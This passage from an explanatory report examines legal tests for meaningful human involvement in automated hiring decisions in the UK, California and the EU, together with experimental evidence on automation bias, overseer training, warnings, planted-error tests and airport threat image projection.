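The ICO says that this list is not exhaustive and that it applies to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. An employer can still re-examine a sample of accepted outputs to measure how well its managers review applications, as in the Dutch examples, but this doesn't add human involvement to the other decisions.

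The involvement must also come before the organisation applies the decision. A manager who reads the applications the morning after software has emailed the rejections is too late. Designing the system or entering data into it does not count as involvement. Hiring managers and psychologists may help configure a scoring model, but they do so long before anyone decides on a particular candidate.

The draft says that organisations "should" record how the human was involved. The ICO distinguishes "should" from "must", which marks a legal requirement, according to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026). But in a dispute, an employer without such records would have trouble showing that its managers did more than glance at an application.

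One of the ICO's examples shows how hard it is to tell from a description whether human involvement is meaningful. A clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO considers this involvement meaningful. But the description would fit both a manager who just read the list of late arrivals and signed the warning, and one who asked the employee about them and learned that the clock was wrong. The first manager could not have discovered the system's mistake.

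Time is the main obstacle to human involvement in large recruitment rounds. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. If a manager spent three minutes on each application, the review would take 500 hours, or more than 13 working weeks for one person. Reading only the 1,000 highest-scoring applications would take 50 hours, but no human would be involved in rejecting the other 9,000 applicants. The ICO acknowledges that companies buy screening tools to reduce human work.

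The ICO does not seem to have published its final guidance yet. Its consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The previous guidance remains available until the final version is published, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO is also preparing a statutory code of practice, which will carry more weight because the regulator takes such codes into account when it enforces the law.

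### The parliamentary committee on independence

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in its 14 September 2026 report on AI regulation. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

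The ICO's five criteria do not include this kind of independence. A manager could have every qualification on the list, read the whole application and still be influenced by the red label at the top, which is how automation bias would normally work. The committee's standard addresses the problem more directly but is much harder to check, because an employer can document a manager's training and authority more easily than how the manager formed an opinion. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have the power to act on an independent judgement in the time available.

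The committee's conclusions are recommendations and do not change the test in Article 22A. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline for replying has passed without any commitments.

### California's definition of human involvement

California sets its requirements for the reviewer in a binding regulation rather than in guidance. The state's privacy agency issued the rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act covers for-profit businesses above certain size thresholds and protects job applicants and employees as well as customers. The rules apply to "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A technology substantially replaces human decision-making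 if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

Section 7001 of the regulations defines human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision. They must review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

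| | UK | California |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reviewer's tasks appear | Draft guidance on Article 22A | The regulation's own definition |
| What the reviewer must know | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output |
| What the reviewer must examine | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
| What the reviewer must be able to change | The decision, before it takes effect | The decision, on the basis of their own analysis |
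| If nobody meaningfully reviews the decision | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a right to contest | Advance notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |
| Date | In force since 5 February 2026 | Compliance by 1 January 2027 |

The UK draft demands more knowledge from the human reviewer. Under the Californian rule, a manager who knows that "red" means a low predicted fit could arguably interpret the output without understanding which groups of applicants the tool tends to underrate. The Californian rule is clearer about what evidence to consider, because it covers relevant information that the system never processed. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam appeal judges objected that nobody had heard the drivers' side, which was information of this kind.

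The manager who glances at red candidates would probably not meet the Californian definition either, because they haven't analysed the score or anything else. But someone who studies the whole file and then defers to the score out of habit could satisfy all three elements. Like Article 22A, the Californian definition doesn't mention automation bias.

A business already using such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, has until 1 January 2027 to comply with these duties. A business that starts later must comply from its first use. In hiring, a business does not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess whether someone can do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. It also does not have to offer one if it lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer. In both cases, it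 must still give notice and access.

An earlier draft of the regulations would also have covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency removed that part in 2025. A recruiter can therefore give a score great weight without bringing the tool under the rules, provided the recruiter does the analysis that the definition requires.

### Turning the duties into procedure

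Neither test specifies how an employer should organise a recruitment round. In the ICO's example of good practice, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and interview answers, looks at additional material such as CVs, and then decides on each person. The review also found practices worth copying. A few employers regularly checked their outcomes for bias and made sure the developers had tested the tools for fairness. Many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which they could adapt to provide the safeguards in Article 22C.

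In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turn Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, including the human oversight duty in Article 14, into a checklist of technical requirements for software developers. They produced it with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Its guiding questions are meant to make developers consider whether a design is adequate and to help them collect evidence of compliance. The researchers illustrate the checklist with a simplified example but leave empirical evaluation for later, so whether it improves oversight is not yet known.

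They apply the list to a recruitment system built on another company's language model, which works in five stages:

1. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions.
2. It converts each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning.
3. It scores each candidate by how closely the two vectors match, or asks a language model for a recommendation.
4. It ranks the candidates and produces a shortlist.
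5. HR staff make the final decision.

Punzi and colleagues present the fifth stage as keeping responsibility with people. Under the ICO's test, that would be true only for applicants on the shortlist. The software excludes the others at the fourth stage, and if no recruiter looks at their applications, that decision is solely automated. A UK employer would have to add a human review before the shortlist or provide the safeguards to everyone left off it.

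The third stage makes such a review difficult. A common way to compare a CV's vector *a* with a job description's vector *b* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. A recruiter who sees 0.62 for one candidate and 0.81 for another knows which text the model places closer to the job description, but not which skill or phrase caused the difference. Older systems that count matching keywords are easier to inspect, though they miss a candidate who describes the right experience in different words.

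When recruitment software uses a third-party model, its maker may not know much more about the model than the recruiter does. Punzi and colleagues describe how, when the model's developer does not provide the necessary technical information, the software maker can be unable to show that it complies and the employer can struggle to oversee the system. This makes it hard to meet the UK's requirement that reviewers understand a system's logic, because an employer cannot teach its managers what its suppliers have not disclosed. The employer could still run its own tests, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in how they word the same experience.

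The ICO expects developers to reconsider how they design and market their tools. For example, a dashboard with a button that rejects all candidates rated red at once would make it easy for managers to skip the review that the employer's policy requires.

### The experiment with recruiters and bankers

Even a manager who reads every application may not notice that an AI system's recommendations are unfair. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that the researchers had programmed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The researchers followed the experiment with interviews and workshops.

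According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own policy unit, participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, because participants' own preferences still affected whom they chose.

This failure differs from the one in the mammography experiment, where radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the advice was wrong. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. They seem to have failed to distinguish good advice from bad, rather than trusted the system too much. Such overseers could have a high override rate and still reject fair advice as readily as unfair advice.

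The participants worked in HR or banking and could reject the recommendations, so on paper they had much of the competence and authority that the British and Californian tests require. The experiment does not show whether detailed training on the particular system would have helped, and decisions in a study have lower stakes than real ones. It is still strong evidence that professional experience and the power to reject recommendations do not make someone a safeguard against discrimination.

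This may be partly because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a recruiter could defend each choice separately, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares the groups. A legal test based on what one reviewer knew and did about one candidate is therefore poorly suited to finding discrimination, however strictly a regulator applies it.

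An employer would also need to check the results as a whole, as a few employers in the ICO's review did through regular bias reviews. It would also need to tell staff when to override the AI, because a manager may have full authority to change a decision without knowing what would justify doing so. Participants interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues put their company's interests ahead of fairness and lacked guidance on rejecting the AI's recommendations.

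### The incentive to add a reviewer

Both sets of rules give employers a reason to involve a person in hiring decisions. In the UK, an employer does not have to provide the safeguards in Article 22C if there is meaningful human involvement. In California, such involvement means that the employer is not using automated decision-making technology, so the duties to give notice and access do not apply either.

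The cost of doing this properly depends on the number of rejections. Suppose the company with 10,000 applicants rejects 9,000 of them at the first stage. It has three ways to do so:

| | Assumption | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Real review | Three minutes for each rejection | 450 hours |
| Open automation | 5% of rejected applicants ask for a human review, which takes 20 minutes | 150 hours |
| Nominal review | Five seconds for each rejection | 12.5 hours |

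These figures are invented, and a company that automated openly would also have to work on explanations and procedures. But the figures show why a company might be tempted to use a nominal reviewer. It saves nearly all the time a real review would take, and few applicants will think to challenge the decision because the company tells them a person made it.

The ICO gives employers two options. They can ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate, or acknowledge that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. The second option is much more attractive than it was under the old Article 22, when an employer without a valid exception could not lawfully automate the rejection at all. In the example above, the second option takes a third of the time of a real review. The law firm Slaughter and May describes the draft guidance as some relaxation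 but no "free pass", and points to the detailed explanation that each person must receive.

It is too early to tell whether employers will be open about how they make these decisions. The ICO collected its evidence before the new articles took effect, and its findings suggest that many employers had misunderstood their own processes rather than tried to evade the rules. A clearer choice should help those employers. It does less to deter a company that knows its reviewers are only clicking through applications, because nominal review still saves it resources and outsiders can rarely see how long a manager spent on each one.

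Detection therefore depends largely on regulators asking for evidence. According to Guildwise HQ's *Where a small business should stop automating* (2026), a software company's blog post, the ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably using automated decisions in recruitment, and they committed to act on its recommendations. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that in the EU, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. Employers that want to show real involvement would do well to start recording how their managers handle rejected candidates.

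## Training trials with physicians who use AI

The EU, British and Californian rules are all based on the assumption that a reviewer can learn to interpret a system's output. Training is also the most direct way to make overseers "aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires. It is less clear whether trained overseers catch more wrong outputs, and researchers have begun to examine this with physicians who use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

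### Trained physicians and flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participants were registered physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

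The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations without errors. For the other 22, they inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Correct advice | Advice wrong in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
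|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because the second group also received three correct ones. If its physicians did as well as the control group on those three cases, their average reasoning score on the three cases with wrong recommendations was about 62%.

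Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done as badly with the flawed advice, or much worse. Researchers would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each receiving either correct or flawed advice. If training protects people, flawed advice should lower trained physicians' scores less than untrained physicians' scores. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians in Pakistan, has the same limitation because all of them received training first.

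The trial also had no group that worked without AI. Part of the gap may therefore have arisen because correct recommendations raised the control group's scores, rather than because the errors lowered the other physicians' scores.

Bad advice still affected the physicians after 20 hours of training, even though they were free to ignore it and had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. The trial's registry entry on MedPath lists time constraints and fatigue among the factors that can worsen automation bias, so the same physicians might perform less well in a busy clinic.

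### Explaining the bias in a flight simulation

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an older experiment that did vary the instruction. In a simulation, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on tasks like those of a pilot. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. An automated aid announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. All the students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

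Skitka compared three versions of the training. One told participants that they *could* check the aid's directives against the instruments, and another that they *must*. The third also instructed participants to verify the directives, but it added that people tend to over-rely on such aids, described errors of omission and commission, and explained how to prevent them.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six | Share |
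|---|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 | 64% |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 | 55% |
| Explanation of the bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Explaining the bias reduced errors of commission by about a third compared with the ordinary training. It had no significant effect on errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all groups.

The instruction to verify had no significant effect on its own, and neither did the word "Verify" next to each directive. This is a problem for software makers that rely mainly on a line in the manual telling users to check every output. Adding a second crew member did not help either. However, the pairs shared a screen and the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems, so this was a much weaker check than the separate verification that the AI Act requires for biometric matches.

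The experiment is good evidence that knowing about automation bias can change behaviour, because Skitka assigned the training at random. But the participants were students, and the experiment does not show whether the effect would last a month, because the test followed a five-minute practice session. Even in the best group, participants followed more than two in five wrong directives.

### Warnings that the system makes mistakes

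A warning is cheaper than a course, and providers can put it directly in the software. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments with 616 people in total, none recruited as medical experts. Participants classified images of fictitious tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. After practising with feedback, most received advice from a simulated AI on 60 images. The advice was wrong for ten images, all with the same mix of cells. Participants then classified another 25 images without the AI.

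The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are approximate averages across its subgroups.

| Experiment | Information before the task | With AI | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
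| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning about errors and bias | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warnings look useful in the first two experiments. In the first, participants who learned the error rate made significantly fewer mistakes than those who received no information, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. They did no worse when the AI was right, so there was no sign of overcorrection. Results for the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" messages did not differ statistically significantly.

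The third experiment repeated the general warning from the second with new participants, but this time it made almost no difference while the AI was on. People without AI misclassified only 4% of the same images, so the task was easy. Vicente and Matute conclude that more extensive or more noticeable measures may be necessary. The task took about 13 or 14 minutes in the second and third experiments, so they don't show whether a warning still works after weeks of use.

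Other research on warnings is also mixed. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even when told the system was unreliable. A research review covered in TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) found that warning labels on organisations' chatbots may be a weak safeguard.

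Outside medicine, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that people who received a warning changed their political attitudes less after exposure to an AI's arguments. The benefit was small but consistent in two preregistered experiments with 3,208 participants. But resisting persuasion is different from detecting errors, because someone wary of everything an AI writes will also resist its good arguments.

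*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, published by the German research centre TRR 318, describes an experiment in which participants trusted an AI less as its advice got worse. Their trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved. A course that shows a system's worst failures could therefore leave overseers too suspicious of a later, better version.

### Accountability for the result

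Researchers' attempts to make people check more carefully by holding them accountable have had conflicting results. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. A later analysis of the same data linked performance instead to whether pilots felt accountable. That is weaker evidence, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

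Burdick, Skitka and colleagues reported more favourable results from two groups of participants in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that making people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions lowered automation bias. But in their hiring experiment, Kupfer and colleagues found no benefit from stressing that participants were responsible for the final decision.

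These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of accountability depends on which task people are accountable for. In six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees, Le and Kunz's *When humans stop thinking* (2026) identified a lack of accountability for monitoring the AI's output as the main cause of complacency. Complex tasks and heavy workloads made the problem worse. A recruiter may know that the hiring decision is theirs and still not expect anyone to ask how they checked the AI's score. Some of the study's measures concern participants' willingness to check or their tendency to make errors, which may not match what employees do over a working year.

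Rewarding accuracy does not solve the problem either. In five experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting to not knowing an answer, although the advice was usually wrong. When they were not paid for accuracy, they were right about a third as often as people without AI, and they were more confident. The effect persisted when the researchers paid for accuracy. An overseer who never says "I don't know" will not refer a doubtful case to a colleague or ask the applicant for more information.

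### Three things a course can teach

A course can teach overseers about automation bias, about where a particular system fails, or about the task itself. The evidence on these three kinds of course differs considerably.

**Knowledge of the bias** has direct experimental support from Skitka's study, but only for errors of commission and only within one session. General lessons about AI may not convey this knowledge. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested training in which people play the role of a language model. The training raised their overall AI literacy score from 51.4 to 55.2 compared with a control group, but did not significantly improve their scores for recognising AI persuasion and dealing with its influence. Since Horowitz and Kahn found the most over-reliance among people with moderate knowledge of AI, a short general course could in principle make some beginners more trusting.

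An overall error rate is not enough to help people catch an AI's mistakes, and knowledge of where the system fails seems more useful. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, participants who received no accuracy information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. Knowing roughly how often the AI failed did not tell them which images to check. The researchers did not test a specific warning, such as "this system mislabels samples with slightly more dark cells than light ones".

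A second Pakistani trial comes closer to testing specific information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 AI-trained physicians who diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial shows that trained physicians could still improve, but not which of the two additions helped. A course cannot rate recommendations for future cases, but it could teach overseers which kinds of case the system handles badly. Participants in the knee MRI experiment had seen examples of wrong diagnoses beforehand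 and were still misled, so a few examples are probably not enough. A more demanding form of training is to have overseers practise with the system's failures.

**Skill in the task** has the most consistent evidence. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment resisted wrong advice better than the others, as did the sports medicine experts in the knee MRI experiment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation of breast imaging decisions, found more advanced radiological training strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09). The simulation had only about 20 participants and used written descriptions instead of images.

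None of these researchers could assign years of experience at random, so experts may differ from beginners in other ways, such as confidence or seniority. Skill also seems to help people notice an error only if they look for it. Vicente and Matute's participants could classify the images almost perfectly on their own, but in the third experiment those with AI got about a third of the critical ones wrong.

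An employer therefore needs to assign overseers who know the subject, because an afternoon's course on AI can't replace that knowledge. A course that explains automation bias is still worthwhile, since it costs little and may reduce some errors.

### Whether skill declines with AI use

If skill is the best protection, an AI system that erodes its overseers' skill will gradually weaken their oversight. Vicente and Matute's third experiment shows one way this can happen. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the images it had got wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. The first group had apparently learned the AI's mistake. People who had been warned misclassified 15%, which was not statistically significantly different from the rate in either of the other groups.

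This differs slightly from losing a skill through lack of practice, which takes longer and is harder to study. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* discusses colonoscopy, among other fields. In a 2025 study at four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The result is a good reason to expect some decline, but not to assume that every profession will lose skill at the same rate.

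There is also a risk that trainees will rely on AI before they acquire the skill. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which piloted a lecture and a chatbot exercise with second-year medical students, notes that there is little empirical research on automation bias at this stage of training. Regular work without AI, which the Dutch data protection authority recommends for overseers, could help both groups. It would also let an organisation check whether its overseers' unaided performance is falling.

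### Article 4 after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act has a separate training duty in Article 4, which covers all AI systems and, unlike Article 14, already applies. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. In July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. Under the new text, providers and deployers explicitly do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

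According to the amendment's recitals, a strict duty would not suit all types of organisation and had created an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. That concern is reasonable, because the duty covers a bakery using a chatbot to write advertisements as well as a hospital using diagnostic software. But under the amended Article 4, an authority can no longer object merely because an employee knows too little; it has to show that the employer's measures were inadequate.

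The measures must still take account of employees' technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which they will use the system, and the people it will affect. A hospital that gives radiologists and receptionists the same one-hour video would struggle to show that it considered these factors.

The Commission accepted fairly modest evidence even under the stricter wording. In its questions and answers on Article 4, it said that organisations did not need to obtain a certificate or measure employees' knowledge, and that they could keep an internal record of their training. It also warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. Under the amended article, the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations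 that include common objectives.

The Dutch data protection authority's guidance goes further. Its four-step plan for AI literacy asks organisations to identify their needs, set objectives, carry out measures and evaluate them, according to SAIG (2026), an online guide to the rules. To complete the last step, an organisation would need some evidence of what its staff had learned.

### A certificate or a test

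A certificate of attendance is useful evidence that an employer took a measure under Article 4. It is much weaker evidence that an overseer is competent, as Article 26(2) requires for high-risk systems, or that oversight is effective under Article 14. Every physician in the first Pakistani trial could have held a certificate for 20 hours of training, yet some of them followed the planted errors.

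A written test shows whether someone can define automation bias or list a system's weaknesses. It fits the word "aware" in Article 14 more closely than a performance test does, but *Train Yourself as an LLM* shows that a general score can rise without any clear improvement in the part that matters for oversight. A performance test would give overseers realistic cases with both right and wrong outputs, and measure how many of each they reject. The right outputs are needed because someone who rejected everything would otherwise get full marks.

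Such a test needs more wrong outputs than a short exercise can contain. With only three wrong outputs, an overseer who normally catches half of all errors would catch all three about one time in eight, and one who normally catches 80% would miss at least one about half the time. With 20 wrong outputs and a pass mark of 14, the weaker overseer would pass only about 6% of the time and the stronger one about 91%. But if the test also included 20 correct outputs and allowed 12.5 minutes per case, as in the Pakistani trials, it would take each person more than eight hours.

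An employer could spread the cases over several months, which would also show whether the effect of training fades. For simpler decisions, such as checking whether a document matches an application, the test might fit into an hour. But overseers who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so their results are likely to be better than their everyday work.

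## Spain's forced error mode and other tests with planted mistakes

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, recommends training and a "forced error" mode to counter automation bias. The mode makes the system produce wrong outputs on purpose so that the deployer can analyse how overseers respond. Both measures appear in AESIA's guide to human oversight under Article 14, revised on 10 December 2025. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it once lawmakers had approved the Digital Omnibus.

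A planted error can show overseers their own mistakes, which a general warning cannot do. The clinicians in the knee MRI experiment who denied that the AI had misled them would have found it harder to do so if they had been shown a list of the wrong diagnoses they had just accepted.

### How the forced error mode works

The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it to test the system before introducing it and to train the people who will oversee it. The deployer can also repeat the exercise later, in a separate environment with the same kind of data and cases as live work. AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because an error planted during live use could lead to a real mistake.

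AESIA gives two invented examples. In the first, a smart insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the second, a system for granting social aid suggests an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official has to reject it and give the right range.

Both examples require the overseer to detect the error and then correct it. A deployer should score detection and correction separately, because a doctor can reject one harmful dose and then enter another.

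In both examples, the error is also visible on the screen. Neither tests what happens when the system fails to raise an alert, for instance when the pump does not warn of dangerous blood values. A deployer that copied the examples would learn about errors of commission but not omission.

The only documentation AESIA asks for on this measure is the provider's manuals describing the function. It does not ask the deployer to record the results, so an inspector could find a well-described test mode that nobody has ever used. The deployer's separate governance document might fill this gap, because AESIA wants it to cover training and an evaluation of what people have learned. AESIA also lets the deployer decide how many errors to plant, what counts as a pass and whether to tell overseers how they did.

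Keeping the mode out of live work makes it safe, but overseers then know they are being tested. Airports avoid this problem by testing baggage screeners during normal work.

### Fictional weapons in airport baggage

Threat image projection (TIP) inserts ready-made images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images that screeners see at work. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing TIP at checkpoints in 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). The agency hoped that showing screeners fictional threats and recording their responses would make them more diligent.

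Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe how the most common form works:

1. The software projects a fictional item onto the image of a real bag. It does this for 1–4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button.
3. The software immediately shows whether the item was fictional.
4. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag further.

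Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who doesn't respond within a set time sees a message about the missed image.

The legal basis is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, which sets detailed rules for aviation security. In the version the UK kept after leaving the EU, TIP equipment must not give the screener any sign that a fictional image is coming. The equipment must display a message when the screener spots or misses a fictional item, when the screener responds to a bag without one, and when an image visibly fails to project. Each screener logs in under a unique identifier, and the system must be able to store individual results for at least 12 months. The aviation authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date.

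*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* also lets TIP count as part of a screener's regular training, but only if the library has at least 6,000 images of 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. These rules are far more specific than anything in the Spanish guide.

Buser and colleagues tested whether screeners' TIP scores predict how well they detect real threats. They analysed about 1.2 million fictional images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding it.

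TIP scores therefore help identify the better screeners, but they were higher than scores on the covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who finds 90% of fictional items should not be expected to find 90% of real threats. They also discuss an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, which found a moderate correlation between TIP scores and covert test results in one data set and none in another.

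The study also doesn't show that TIP makes screeners better, because all of them worked with it and there was no comparison group. Scores rose over the four years, but that may be only because screeners became familiar with the images.

Applying these results to AI oversight requires some caution because the X-ray machines in the study had no automated explosive detection. The screeners were searching for threats themselves rather than checking a machine's conclusion, so the results are better evidence about vigilance than about whether people defer to a recommendation. A closer equivalent for AI would be a bag that the software had marked as safe but that contained a fictional gun.

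### Why rare errors are easier to miss

TIP is meant to improve detection as well as measure it, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Buser and colleagues cite experiments by Wolfe, Godwin, Menneer and others that found this "target prevalence effect" in visual search. It occurs partly because people who rarely see a target become more inclined to answer that nothing is there.

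Their eyesight or knowledge need not get worse for this to happen. Suppose each output gives an overseer some degree of suspicion, and that wrong outputs score on average two standard deviations higher on this scale than right ones. The overseer rejects everything above a threshold. If both kinds of score follow a normal distribution, moving the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected |
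|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two averages | 84% | 16% |
| One standard deviation higher | 50% | 2% |

The overseer's ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones is the same in both rows. The higher threshold can be sensible when errors are rare. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the lower threshold catches about eight of them but rejects 157 correct outputs, while the higher one catches five and rejects about 23.

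A test in which half the outputs are wrong encourages the lower threshold. The overseer in this example might catch 84% of errors in the test and 50% at work, without trying any harder in the test.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they worked without it. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people become worse at noticing infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they monitor for them. Errors are therefore easier to notice in a short test with many of them than during long use of a reliable system.

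A deployer that wants a realistic measure of detection should therefore spread a small share of planted errors over ordinary working days. The extra errors may themselves keep overseers alert, so detection may fall below the measured level if the deployer stops planting them.

### Meeting failures during training

Planted errors can also serve as practice. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis against the system's own readings.

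The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also failed to report two of the ten faults during training. These students recorded every fault they noticed and received feedback after each round, so that they could not overlook the failures. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly, then missed one, later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

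| Event in the test | Had met missed alarms in training | Had only been warned |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

Practice with missed alarms sharply reduced errors of omission at the first failure. By the second failure, the students who had only received a warning had almost caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In a real workplace, that first failure could have seriously harmed a patient or applicant.

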